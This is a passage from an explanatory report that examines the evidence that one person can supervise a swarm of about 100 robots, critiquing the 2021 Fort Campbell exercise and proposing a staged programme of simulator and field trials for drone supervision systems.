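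### One commander and about 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Adams also led the study of Wing's delivery pilots. The swarm evidence comes from a November 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A commander wearing a virtual reality headset sent small drones and ground robots into a mock town. The commander mostly chose tactics, such as surveying a building, and software could pick the robots and plan their routes.

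Only two people served as commander. Both had helped build the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. The researchers collected data in 12 shifts, but because of rain, four of these took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots.

The figure of 100 also needs some explanation. In one closely analysed shift, a single commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. In the final shift, the team deployed 110 vehicles, but both commanders worked at once.

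The researchers estimated workload every five seconds from a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, plus a microphone and a noise meter. They used neural networks to turn these signals into scores for mental, physical, speech and hearing workload, but the networks had been trained on data from a different task, the supervision of one simulated aircraft. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average from a model for visual workload. One commander considered visual work the largest part of the job, and a fixed value can't show when there was too much to look at. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values drawn from the good ones.

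Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3%) were above the threshold for overload. That suggests the work was usually manageable, but all the estimates came from two people and may not apply to others. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the estimates, averaging 33 out of 100 compared with 47. The sensors may have been picking up stress. On the day that important visitors watched, one commander's estimated physical workload reached the overload range although that person was hardly moving.

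Workload also came in bursts, which the 3% figure does not show. During the visitors' 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest stretch of overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, while the team struggled with a failing mobile network. The researchers asked for ratings about every ten minutes, but that day they were distracted and missed one that was due when estimated workload was high.

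The exercise showed several other things that a short simulated mission leaves out:

- **Wind.** Gusts reached 28 miles per hour on the day of the network trouble, and some older drones began dropping from the sky soon after launch. The commander could not recall them until position data returned.
- **Lost links.** On another occasion, positions on the display were half a minute or more out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said.
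- **Real consequences.** The same commander once had to pick out only the simulated drones from a mixed group, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.
- **Long shifts.** Shifts lasted up to three and a half hours. On the visitors' day, one commander's fatigue rating rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours.
- **Loss of novelty.** The commanders had worked on the project for four years, so the appeal of a new system had probably worn off. But developers have other reasons to rate their own system kindly, and nobody measured how an ordinary soldier's trust would change over weeks of use.

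A single commander also depends on many other people. During the shifts, colleagues swapped batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed orders to the robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the same programme, lists five human roles, including a "swarm health engineer" and field support staff.

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* connects the result to delivery drones. The exercise shows that such supervision is possible for two expert developers with a support crew, but not how many drones a newly trained employee could supervise or how much a company would save on staff.

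### Later field trials

In more recent trials, soldiers have operated the equipment. ASDNews' *Successful Trial Paves the Way for Improved Reconnaissance on Army Operations* (2025) reports that a single operator in a British trial controlled three uncrewed vehicles, which detected and classified threats. In June 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), Australian, US and British soldiers programmed drone swarms that searched for targets on Salisbury Plain in England. These operators are closer to the eventual users than the developers at Fort Campbell were. But completing a task does not show how hard the operator worked or whether they would have caught a software mistake.

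Researchers can sometimes learn something new from past trials. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) traces how the trust of the people involved changed over time, using records from tests run for a different purpose on a small two-seat plane that can fly itself. A drone team could do the same with its chat logs and flight data if it saved them and had the operators' consent.

### A sequence of studies

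Developers, buyers and regulators need different evidence, and no single study can provide all of it. A sensible programme has three stages.

| Stage | Set-up | What a developer can claim | What a buyer can conclude | What a regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem finding | 5 to 15 intended users in a simulator, with new users after each fix | "We found these problems and fixed them" | The product is worth testing further | The developer looked for foreseeable errors, but their frequency is unknown |
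| Controlled comparison with planted errors | A few dozen operators from one occupation, using both the AI and good planning software | "Workload fell by this much in the simulator, and operators caught this many of the planted errors" | Whether the AI beats the current software for similar operators | Whether supervision breaks down under test conditions |
| Field trial | Trained operators who did not build the system, working full shifts in varied weather | "Crews of this size supervised this many drones in these conditions" | How many staff and how much training to pay for | Whether to allow use within the limits tested |

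Problem finding comes first because it takes few resources and because a confusing button would distort later results. The second stage is sized to detect the smallest benefit that matters, using the power calculations described earlier.

Planting errors is riskier in the field than in a simulator. One option is to mix real and simulated vehicles, as at Fort Campbell, and let only a simulated drone take the wrong route. The display must let the safety crew, but not the operator being tested, easily tell the two apart. The operator should also be unable to send a real drone near people by mistake, the danger that worried the commander.

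Field trials will usually be too small to prove that serious errors are rare. If ten crews complete their shifts without a dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 26% of crews. A regulator could therefore approve operations with limits on the number of drones, wind speed and shift length, and require the operator to report incidents. It could relax the limits as more crews build up a record.

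After some changes, a product should repeat an earlier stage of testing. If a developer replaces the language model, the new one may misread orders that the old one read correctly, or write more persuasive messages, so the planted-error comparison needs repeating even if the screen looks the same. A larger fleet or a new type of mission needs another field trial.
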